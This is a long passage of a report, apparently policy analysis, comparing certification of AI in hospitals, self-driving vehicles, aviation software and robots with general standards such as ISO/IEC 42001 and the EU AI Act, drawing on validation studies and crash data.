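| Object | Health care organisations that use AI | Organisations that use AI, develop it or do both | Radiology facilities that use AI |
| Criteria | Five areas, from governance to training | Common standards, plus separate ones for users and developers | Governance, security, technical integration, local testing, training and monitoring |
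| Evidence | Policies on AI use, plans to reduce bias, staff training, information for patients | Users' management, testing and training plans; developers' records on data, testing and drift | Inventory of AI tools, local acceptance tests, performance monitoring |
| Surveillance | The hospital monitors its tools; the launch announcement gave no timetable for outside checks | The holder evaluates its plan yearly; URAC can change the standards at once after a safety problem | The facility monitors continuously; the pilot has yet to start |
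| First awards | July 2026 | August 2026 | None yet |

In all three programmes, the certificate holder does most of the checking after the award. This is sensible if the hospital notices problems and acts on them. But the reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more honest included unannounced rechecks, and none of the three bodies has said it will do any for AI.

The radiology programme comes closest to establishing whether a tool works. Radiologists can compare an AI finding with their own reading of the same scan, and the American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that collects results from many sites. The college says a facility can use the registry to compare a tool's performance with national benchmarks for identical or similar products. If a facility's tool misses twice as many fractures as the same product does elsewhere, the cause is probably local, such as an unusual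 scanner setting.

### Why a tool can fail at a new hospital

The best-known case is a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, which supplies medical-records software to many American hospitals, offered them the model, and hundreds used it although the FDA had not reviewed it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The main measure was the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. That chance is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for a coin toss. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

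The alerts were also inaccurate. At the threshold the researchers studied, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, but the patient had sepsis in only 843 of them. It missed sepsis in another 1,709 stays, about two-thirds of all stays with sepsis. Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

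A tool can also become less useful at a new site because the disease is rarer there, even if it recognises the disease equally well. In Michigan the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of other patients. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays, so roughly one alert in eight was right. If another hospital had the same two rates but only 2% of its patients developed sepsis, the model would correctly flag 66 out of 10,000 patients and wrongly flag 1,666. Only about one alert in 26 would be right, and nurses might reasonably start to ignore the alerts.

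Later research suggests that the sepsis model was not unusual. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on data from outside the original source. Performance fell for 81% of them, and fell substantially for 24%. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) found that the Epic model's performance varied considerably even among nine hospitals in the same network. A certificate for a whole network is therefore poor evidence about a tool that the network tested at only one hospital.

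A local test can itself be misleading. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) re-examined the Michigan data and found that the model's predictions made before doctors recognised the problem were about as good as a coin toss. The model had partly relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. An assessor who checks only that a local test report exists would miss this, so the criteria should require hospitals to test a warning tool on information available before anyone has acted.

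Many hospitals do no local testing of their AI tools. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. Certification could improve these figures, and it would help more if it also required hospitals to publish how many tools they had tested and how many they had rejected or switched off. A hospital with fifty tools and no rejections may not be testing them rigorously.

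### The dispute over assurance laboratories

Specialist laboratories could test AI for hospitals that struggle to do it themselves. Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*. The laboratories would test models on data from several health systems, report how well they worked for different groups of patients, and help to monitor the models later. The group that wrote the proposal included several leading figures in CHAI and two federal officials. CHAI planned to certify the laboratories.

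The main argument for the idea is cost. Most hospitals have no data scientists, and a laboratory could test a tool once for all of them.

Critics objected to who would be in charge. CHAI's members have included Microsoft, Google and large academic hospitals that develop their own AI, so a small company might have to submit its product to a laboratory linked to its competitors. It would also have to pay for the test, which would hurt a start-up more than Microsoft. In 2024 several Republican members of Congress warned the FDA about these conflicts of interest. The two federal officials gave up their seats on CHAI's board that year, and the Trump administration has since distanced itself from the organisation.

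CHAI responded in October 2024 by publishing draft rules that would require laboratories to disclose their commercial ties and follow ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Disclosure is a weak remedy if the developer can still choose the laboratory. Assigning laboratories at random for a fixed fee would address more of the problem, though it would not make the test cheaper for a start-up.

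Another objection, a technical one, is that a laboratory's data may not resemble the patients at a particular hospital, so a tool could pass in the laboratory and still fail at the hospital. Youssef and colleagues (2023) argued in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each site should test a model before using it and periodically afterwards. Two of them, Michael Pencina and Nigam Shah, also co-wrote the proposal for laboratories. The positions are compatible if a laboratory screens out bad products and each hospital then runs a smaller test.

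The Joint Commission's certificate doesn't depend on these laboratories, but the dispute is still relevant. Fierce Healthcare describes CHAI's playbooks as the framework for earning the certificate, so an organisation whose members include technology companies has shaped the requirements for hospitals. One risk is that such criteria leave hospitals with monitoring work that vendors could do more cheaply. The Joint Commission did consult more than 20 other groups, and publishing who asked for each requirement would help outsiders judge how much influence the vendors had.

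### Small and rural hospitals

Small hospitals have fewer staff to test AI and fewer patients to test it on. Suppose a rural hospital treats 70 sepsis cases a year and its model detects a third of them. Because of chance alone, the model's true detection rate could plausibly be between about 22% and 44%. With Michigan's 2,552 cases, the range is only about 31% to 35%. If ten of the 70 patients belong to a minority group, the rural hospital can learn almost nothing about bias from them in a year, however good its procedures are.

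Accreditors say they take an organisation's size into account. Griffin told Fierce Healthcare that URAC would not expect a community clinic and a large academic hospital to have identical procedures. URAC asks each one how it vets and monitors its tools, and doesn't require a large AI department. The Joint Commission's leaders likewise told Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, that their certificate suits organisations from major health systems to small rural clinics.

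This flexibility lets small providers take part, but it makes certificates harder to compare. One certified hospital may have tested a tool on 5,000 of its own patients, while another relied on a report from the vendor. The guidance behind the Joint Commission's scheme allows hospitals to get their monitoring from vendors. This may be the only realistic choice for a clinic with no data scientist, but it amounts to first-party assessment, which certifiers should disclose on the certificate.

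Uptake of ARCH-AI, the radiologists' earlier recognition program, suggests that large health systems may apply first. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined, an average of 44 facilities each. A small clinic in such a system can use the system's experts, but an independent clinic can't and would gain more from pooling its results with similar hospitals that use the same tool, as radiology facilities can through Assess-AI. A certifier could accept the pooled results as evidence if each hospital also briefly checked for local faults such as missing data.

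### What ECRI's error reports could add

Some faults are too rare for even a large hospital to recognise. Suppose an AI note-taker leaves a serious drug allergy out of one record in 20,000, and a hospital uses it for 10,000 records a year. The error would occur there about once every two years, and if anyone noticed it, the hospital would probably blame a member of staff. A body that collected reports from 100 such hospitals could receive up to 50 a year and identify the product as the cause.

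ECRI, an American non-profit that studies patient safety and tests medical equipment, is well placed to do this. It named AI the top health technology hazard for 2025 and AI chatbot misuse the top hazard for 2026. It also runs a patient safety organisation, which the government lists under a 2005 law. Hospitals can send it confidential accounts of errors and near misses, which courts generally can't make them hand over in a lawsuit. ECRI's analysts look for patterns and warn other hospitals without revealing who reported the problem.

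The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend this kind of "blinded" reporting for AI, and suggest including near misses, biased outputs and sudden drops in performance after an update. It would cover software that the FDA doesn't regulate, whose problems hospitals don't have to report to the agency. A useful report would name the product, its version and the task, because "the AI made a mistake" would not help ECRI find the cause.

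Voluntary reports can't show how often a tool fails. A product with 40 reports may be worse than one with 10, or it may have more users, or users who report problems more diligently. Staff may also not realise that AI contributed to an error. The 2005 law bars accreditors from making hospitals reveal their communications with a patient safety organisation, so the Joint Commission can check that a hospital has a reporting process but can't require it to show what it reported.

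ECRI's warnings would be more useful to the whole scheme than to any single review. If ECRI found that an AI note-taker was leaving out patients' allergies, a certifier could require every certificate holder using the affected version to test it within a week. URAC already says it can update its standards immediately in response to a safety issue and notify everyone it has accredited.

### Does accreditation improve patients' outcomes?

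Nobody has yet shown that patients do better at hospitals with an AI certificate, and the first certificate was awarded only a few months ago. The much longer record of ordinary hospital accreditation gives little reason to expect large benefits.

The largest American comparison is *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, which Lam, Figueroa and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2018. They studied about 4.2 million Medicare patients at 4,400 hospitals. Private bodies, mostly the Joint Commission, had accredited 3,337 of these hospitals, and state inspectors had reviewed the other 1,063.

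| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience (out of 5) | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only two of these differences are too large to be explained by chance. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions for medical conditions, and state-inspected hospitals had slightly happier patients. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those with another private accreditor.

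The study compares two kinds of inspection, so it can't show what would happen without inspection. It also can't rule out that different kinds of hospital choose different inspectors. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a hospital is safer because it paid for the better-known certificate.

*The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon et al., 2003) reports a randomised trial of 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, half of which entered an accreditation programme. Over about two years, those hospitals went from meeting 38% of the standards to 76%, while the others stayed at about 37%. Nurses in the programme thought care had improved, but the other measures of quality changed little. The trial was small and short, but the result looks like means-ends decoupling.

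Hospital inspections may reduce deaths while they are under way. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined unannounced Joint Commission visits to 1,984 hospitals. Among patients admitted during the week of a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. In major teaching hospitals the figure fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. The researchers couldn't tell what staff did differently. The improvement didn't last, which favours frequent checks over a single inspection every few years.

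AI certifiers could produce better evidence than this from the start. Ten pilot sites are too few to detect a modest effect, but if the radiologists' programme later has more applicants than it can review at once, the college could choose at random which facilities to review first. Assess-AI data could then show whether the same scan-reading AI tools missed fewer fractures at facilities that had gone through accreditation than at those still waiting.

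## How are self-driving vehicles and aircraft with AI certified?

Regulators increasingly certify self-driving vehicles by examining the maker's evidence and argument for their safety, because no practical amount of test driving could prove beforehand that they are safe. Aviation authorities are moving toward the same approach for neural networks, which they can't check line by line as they do ordinary aircraft software. Most of these approvals are compulsory, unlike the AI certificates for hospitals.

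### Approval before sale, or the maker's word

In type approval, a regulator must approve a design before the maker can sell anything built to it. A car maker in the EU gives an approval authority its design documents and some sample cars. A test organisation appointed by the authority checks parts such as the brakes and lights, and the authority then approves the type. The maker can build any number of copies, subject to later checks that they match the approved design.

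American car makers certify their own cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, and each maker decides whether its car meets them and can start selling it without government approval. NHTSA tests some cars afterwards and can order a recall. Federal law requires its standards to be specific and objective, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Self-certification relies on that precision. If a standard sets a maximum stopping distance, for example, the maker and the regulator should agree on whether a car meets it.

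No U.S. federal standard covers how well an automated system drives. NHTSA has studied how 81 of its existing standards apply to automated vehicles, but a car could meet every rule on brakes and mirrors and still fail to detect a cyclist. Some states, including California, partly address this by requiring permits for driverless cars.

Aircraft makers need approval in advance on both sides of the Atlantic, and for software that approval rests on a very thorough paper trail.

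### Tracing aircraft software line by line

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. It has five levels, and the strictest applies to software whose failure could cause a crash.

Suppose an aircraft must sound a horn if it is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers break that requirement into more detailed ones, and programmers write code for each. Reviewers then check that every requirement leads to some code and a test, and that every line of code traces back to a requirement. The second check catches code that nobody asked for, which might do something unexpected in flight.

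At the strictest level, tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough for the horn:

- Low with the gear up, the horn sounds.
- Low with the gear down, it stays silent.
- High with the gear up, it stays silent.

A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

This method shows that the code does what the requirements ask. It can't show that the requirements are wise, as the 737 MAX demonstrated.

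Suppose an aircraft uses a neural network to find the runway in a camera picture. The code that runs the network is mostly multiplication and addition, and engineers can trace it in the usual way. But the network's behaviour depends on perhaps millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can identify which ones make it ignore a road that looks like a runway. A single picture may run every line of the code, so complete test coverage is weak evidence that the network works. Engineers can't test every possible picture either, since there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible 100-by-100-pixel images in 256 shades of grey.

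The chain also breaks at the requirements, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are a runway. The training pictures therefore serve as part of the requirement. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, reviewed existing aerospace standards to find where they fail for machine learning and what a new standard would need.

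### Learning assurance

The proposed replacement extends the paper trail to the data and the training. It is called learning assurance, and it came out of a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. For the runway finder, the work would go roughly like this:

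1. The developer defines the operating conditions, such as daylight approaches to paved runways.
2. It collects pictures and shows that they are correctly labelled and cover those conditions.
3. It trains the network and records how, so that a reviewer can follow each decision.
4. It tests the network on pictures kept out of the training.
5. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and tests it again, because the conversion can change the results.
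6. It tests the whole system, including what happens when the network is wrong.

Step 2 is harder than it looks. Four kinds of light, five of weather, three runway surfaces and ten distances make 600 combinations. A collection of 300,000 pictures averages 500 per combination, but may have only three pictures of a wet concrete runway at dusk. An assessor can find that gap by counting, but it is much harder to notice a condition that nobody listed, such as sand blown across the runway.

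Regulators also have to decide how much evidence is enough at each step. EASA commissioned a two-year research project to identify concrete ways to comply. One of the three contractors was LNE, the French laboratory that certifies companies' AI development processes.

SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, through a committee created in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. That August, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but it is unclear whether it did. EUROCAE lists mid-2027 as the target for some companion documents, including one on gaps in the standard for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

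Even after publication, regulators would still need to accept the standard as a way to meet their rules. Until they do, a company with a neural network to certify will probably have to negotiate much of the method with its regulator.

### The safety case

Car regulators had no equivalent of DO-178C to revise, and they have turned to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL, the electrical testing organisation, published a standard for such arguments, UL 4600, in 2020. It lists hazards and questions that a developer of an autonomous product has to address, and calls for an independent assessment of the answers. It does not prescribe any particular technology or test.

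Part of a robotaxi's safety case might run as follows, with invented evidence:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The car poses no unreasonable risk on Phoenix streets with limits up to 45 mph |
| Supporting claim | It detects pedestrians at night in time to stop |
| Argument | It uses laser sensors, which don't need street lighting |
| Evidence | 5,000 night tests on a track, plus records from 2 million miles with a safety driver |
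| A reviewer's challenge | Did any of the test pedestrians push a bicycle, or cross away from a crossing? |

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software had not been designed to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A good reviewer might have found that omission by reviewing the design documents.

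A safety case can also become an exercise in justifying what the maker already believes. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards. This happened even though an independent adviser was involved, so a reviewer has to look for flaws and not just sign off.

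### What the UN adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. They do not cover driver-assistance systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The regulations come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 has much the same content but also suits countries that don't, such as the United States.

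Both texts combine several kinds of evidence. The maker must run an audited safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding and handling hazards from design until the last car is retired. It must define the conditions the system will operate in, including the roads, weather and traffic. It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and put the results into a safety case. The cars must carry a device that records what the system did, and once they are in use, the maker must monitor them and report safety problems to the authorities.

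Audits, track tests and simulation each make up for a weakness in another. An audit that checks only procedures could miss unsafe cars, just as companies certified to ISO 14001 can follow every procedure and still pollute. An auditor could instead pick one near miss from the fleet's records and find out who saw it, what they decided and whether a fix reached the cars. Track tests are realistic but few. Simulation can rerun one scenario, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, with ten walking speeds, ten distances and ten levels of light, but the results are only as good as the simulator. Sidley explains that authorities will judge whether a simulator is credible and may demand more tests. Authorities should choose some of the scenarios themselves, because a maker can cheat on a test it knows in advance, as Volkswagen did by programming diesel cars to run their full emissions controls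 only during tests.

The rules set no numerical pass mark. They state, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that it should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lists a British proposal that each maker explain how it applies the careful-driver test, and accepts that approaches may differ. One maker could model an imaginary good driver's reaction times while another lists good driving habits, and both might win approval for cars that behave differently in the same emergency.

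This flexibility makes the approving authority's judgement very important. Countries that apply a regulation under the type-approval treaty normally accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer has some reason to look for a lenient authority, much as factories in Gujarat looked for lenient auditors. When Switzerland asked whether a provision on authorities' competence would also bind those that accept another authority's approval, Britain's representative replied that it would bind only the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

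The type-approval rules are not yet in force. The formal notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which will be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month. The European Union already has its own type-approval law for automated driving, which also adds the maker's safety documentation to conventional tests.

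The global text does not automatically change US rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of the text, but can report that it is unable to. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy it into law. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, covers safety cases, but Smart Cities Dive reported that at a hearing on the draft, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies would not have to submit them routinely to the regulator. Unless someone outside the company reviews its safety case, the company is still certifying itself.

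The drafters are already working on amendments. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan might have helped Waymo during the San Francisco power cut.

### Why test driving can't settle it

It would be simpler to drive the cars until everyone was satisfied. The trouble is that fatal crashes are rare, even with human drivers.

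Suppose a car has fatal crashes at a rate of r per mile, independently of one another. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs enough miles that a car with rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

In 2013, road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower death rate, a test fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 200 cars, each covering 300 miles a day, would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

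That requirement assumes no fatal crashes. One fatal crash during testing raises it to about 435 million miles. If the car is only 20% safer than human drivers, the tester needs roughly 6 billion miles for a 50% chance of proving it.

At 5 million miles a week, a fleet would take just over a year to cover 275 million miles, and the developer would have updated the software many times by then. The early miles would count as evidence about the latest version only if someone could show that the updates did not make the software less safe. The tester would also have to put thousands of cars on public roads before knowing whether they were safe.

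Aviation has a stricter target, with regulators wanting an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion failure-free hours, so engineers avoid relying on one component. If a system that locates the runway makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, and a separate monitor misses one in 10,000 of those errors, the combination fails about once in a billion hours. Testers could check the first system's error rate in about 300,000 hours. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the systems fail independently, and low sun could cause both to fail if both use cameras.

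### What driverless crash data now show

Waymo's driving record is long enough to try the calculation on real data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows approximate counts derived from Waymo's published rates and differences, and adds the 3/r mileage.

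| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 58 | 3 |
| Death (national rate, 2013) | 0.0109 | 275 million | – | Not published separately |

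The reductions in injuries are far too large to plausibly be due to chance. Even the smallest count, three crashes with a serious injury or death, is consistent with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%. Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes around Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two there, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

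Waymo made the comparison itself, although it used crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and outsiders can download the data. Some of its choices favour Waymo. It raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the data don't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, careful driver, who is closer to the UN benchmark. The count also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a driver swerves round a stranded taxi and hits someone else.

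Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its total is close to the threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only if there are no deaths. The threshold is also based on the 2013 death rate for all types of American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets, without freeways.

The crash data are strong evidence that Waymo's fleet injured far fewer people than average drivers would have in those five areas. They provide no evidence about the safety of other companies' cars, and only weak evidence about the safety of Waymo's own cars in snow, which is rare in those areas. They also became available too late to inform the decision to deploy the cars. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a version is ready, and the crash data to check afterwards whether that judgement was sound.

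A regulator could use the same sequence, approving a small fleet based on a safety case and then allowing more cars once the rate of injury crashes stays below a set limit. Injury crashes are common enough to count within months.

### Certifying robots

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out that cars usually stay on the road, whereas robots that use AI to perceive and act in the physical world, such as home helpers and security patrols, can enter homes, shops and schools. They found no adequate process for certifying these robots. They argue that laboratories that now test a machine's materials and locks can't be expected to assess its judgement as well.

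One proposal would have governments require robots with AI to pass safety evaluations and obtain a certificate before public use. Each robot would come with a "model card" that describes its training, benchmark results, safety measures and the settings it was designed for. Lawmakers could forbid its use in other settings, and auditors would inspect the makers. The requirements would rise with the risk, so a children's toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine. A national laboratory or private firms could do the testing. As a stricter option, governments could allow only robots with quantitative proof of their safety.

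The plan resembles the UN's rules for cars, but several of its parts don't exist yet. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that there are few good benchmarks for robots. Their example is a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict what will happen next. A test could cover that case, but nobody will list every combination of knives, pets, hot oil and toddlers that a robot could encounter in a kitchen. Attackers can also use prompts to make some robots act dangerously, just as they can with chatbots.

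Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers' crash rates, but nobody seems to record how often human helpers seriously injure someone per hour of housework. If 1,000 home robots each worked two hours a day for a year without seriously injuring anyone, their serious-injury rate would be below about one in 240,000 hours by the 3/r rule, but a certifier couldn't tell whether that was safer than a human helper.

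Perlo and colleagues also want "black boxes" that record what a robot sensed before an accident. They see a contradiction between the EU's machinery rules, which require safety data to be kept for a year, and its AI Act, which sets a minimum of six months. A maker can satisfy both by keeping the data for a year. They also raise a more serious problem with privacy, because a home robot's recorder would film the inside of someone's house.

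The EU's machinery rules already contain one idea from transport, that a machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This rule is practical for a robot that mows a fenced lawn, but much less so for one sold as able to help with anything.

### What makes certification workable in transport

**Defined operating conditions** let an assessor test a limited range of situations, and let the product enforce those limits. A robotaxi can refuse a trip outside its mapped area, whereas an AI essay marker may not detect that a pupil is 11 and outside its intended age range. The limits help less when conditions change around a car that is already driving, as they did when San Francisco's traffic lights went out.

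**Agreed harms**, such as broken legs, give everyone the same thing to count. Police reports record a broken leg in much the same way whether a human or an AI was driving. People agree less about harms other than injuries. When the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the UN's definition of other road users, some experts asked whether cars would have to respond to insects, and the question went to a later meeting. Blocked streets are a more pressing example, because a fleet that injures few people can still delay an ambulance.

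**Mandatory incident reports** made the comparison with human drivers possible. Without them, each company could publish data only from the months when its results were good. NHTSA's reports cover even minor collisions, but at the same hearing on the SELF DRIVE Act, Representative Lori Trahan asked for more data on unexpected stops and their effect on emergency crews. In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to continue the crash reports for another three years in a shorter form.

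Reports are useful to a regulator only if companies file them honestly and the regulator can take a fleet off the road. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's early accounts to regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company soon stopped driverless trips nationwide.

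That suspension caused little disruption because passengers could take another taxi. The decision to suspend would be much harder in a city where most people relied on one company's cars, because a single fault in their shared software could force the regulator to either accept a known danger or strand most residents.

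## Should each sector have its own scheme, or should one certificate serve all?

Each sector needs its own tests of how an AI product affects patients, pupils or borrowers. But hospitals, schools and banks don't each need to audit the company that sells the product or retest the same underlying model. Health care and transport could build on inspectors and approval authorities that existed before AI. Many other industries have neither, and a company that sells to them may only be able to get a general certificate.

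### The general certificates on offer

ISO and IEC published the best-known general standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. The organisation chooses which parts of its business to include. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA calls the standard AI's first global trust mark.

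A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025 and sets requirements for how certifiers audit and certify AI management systems. UKAS, the British accreditation body, accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026. Any certificate from 2024 therefore came from a certifier that nobody had yet checked against ISO/IEC 42006, so buyers should check when a certificate was issued as well as whose logo it carries.

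That first certifier, the British Standards Institution (BSI), also assesses products. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reported three new schemes in October. The biometric scheme covers remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by physical or behavioural traits.

Germany's TÜV organisations, testing firms best known for inspecting cars, will open a joint AI certification programme in 2027. In September 2026 they still expected to start by the end of that year, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*. They have piloted the programme with a software company, a police force and a supplier to the care sector. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, reports that the final criteria will draw on lessons from these pilots,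 so the details in the table may change.

| Certificate or scheme | What it attests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has a working system for managing AI, within the scope it chose | Whether any of its AI products is accurate, fair or safe |
| TÜV AI Core Check | A system outside the high-risk category meets basic quality and safety requirements | Anything beyond the basics |
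| TÜV AI Risk Coverage | The supplier limits the risks of a particular use, judging by documents and site visits | How the system behaves in tests |
| TÜV AI Assurance | In addition, selected properties pass a test, such as coping with unexpected input | Every property that nobody selected |
| BSI, biometrics | Documents, quality management and other evidence meet the EU's AI Act | Whether the police or a shop should use the system at all |
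| BSI, language models | How well a large language model performs | Uses that the test doesn't resemble |
| BSI, product risk management | How a company manages a product's risks | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable in a particular industry |
| Japan's C certification | A company knows which AI it uses and can assess and respond to the risks | The AI itself, and any subsidiary that is a separate legal entity |
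| Austria's TRUSTED AI | A system has the quality and trustworthiness its defined use requires | Every other use |

The Japan Deep Learning Association created the C certification ("C" for "core") for companies that find ISO/IEC 42001 too demanding to start with. It has four criteria and leaves out internal audits and management reviews. In *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート*, a sponsored interview on the business magazine website 日経ビジネス電子版, the association's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, says that a certified company will be better able to explain itself after an incident. Applicants first get help from an approved consulting firm, and then the association reviews them. The consulting firms are members of the association, so it passes or fails its own members' work.

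TRUSTED AI has a similar weakness. The testing firm TÜV AUSTRIA, a research centre and a university own the company that developed the scheme. According to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a release from the company, a customer can buy everything from a first analysis of its shortcomings to the final certificate, which TÜV AUSTRIA issues. In its favour, the scheme examines the product itself, including its robustness and measured performance, and judges it for one defined use.

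A general scheme that judges each product for its own use still needs someone to decide what counts as good enough. If they decide afresh for each applicant, two certified products may have passed quite different tests. Common Criteria had this problem until user groups wrote protection profiles for whole types of product.

### How the EU's AI Act mixes the two approaches

The AI Act has one set of duties for all high-risk systems. The supplier of an essay marker and the supplier of a loan-scoring program must both manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and make the system suitably accurate and secure. The Act doesn't specify how accurate the system must be. The sector determines who checks compliance and when the duties begin.

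| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as marking exams or scoring loan applicants | The supplier itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric uses | The supplier in some cases, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, which is often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
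| Machinery | Whoever the machinery law requires, under AI rules the EU has yet to add to it | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | The authorities and assessors in each sector's own law | When each sector's law includes them |

The duties in the first three rows were originally due to start in August 2026 or August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Some other duties have already started. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious.

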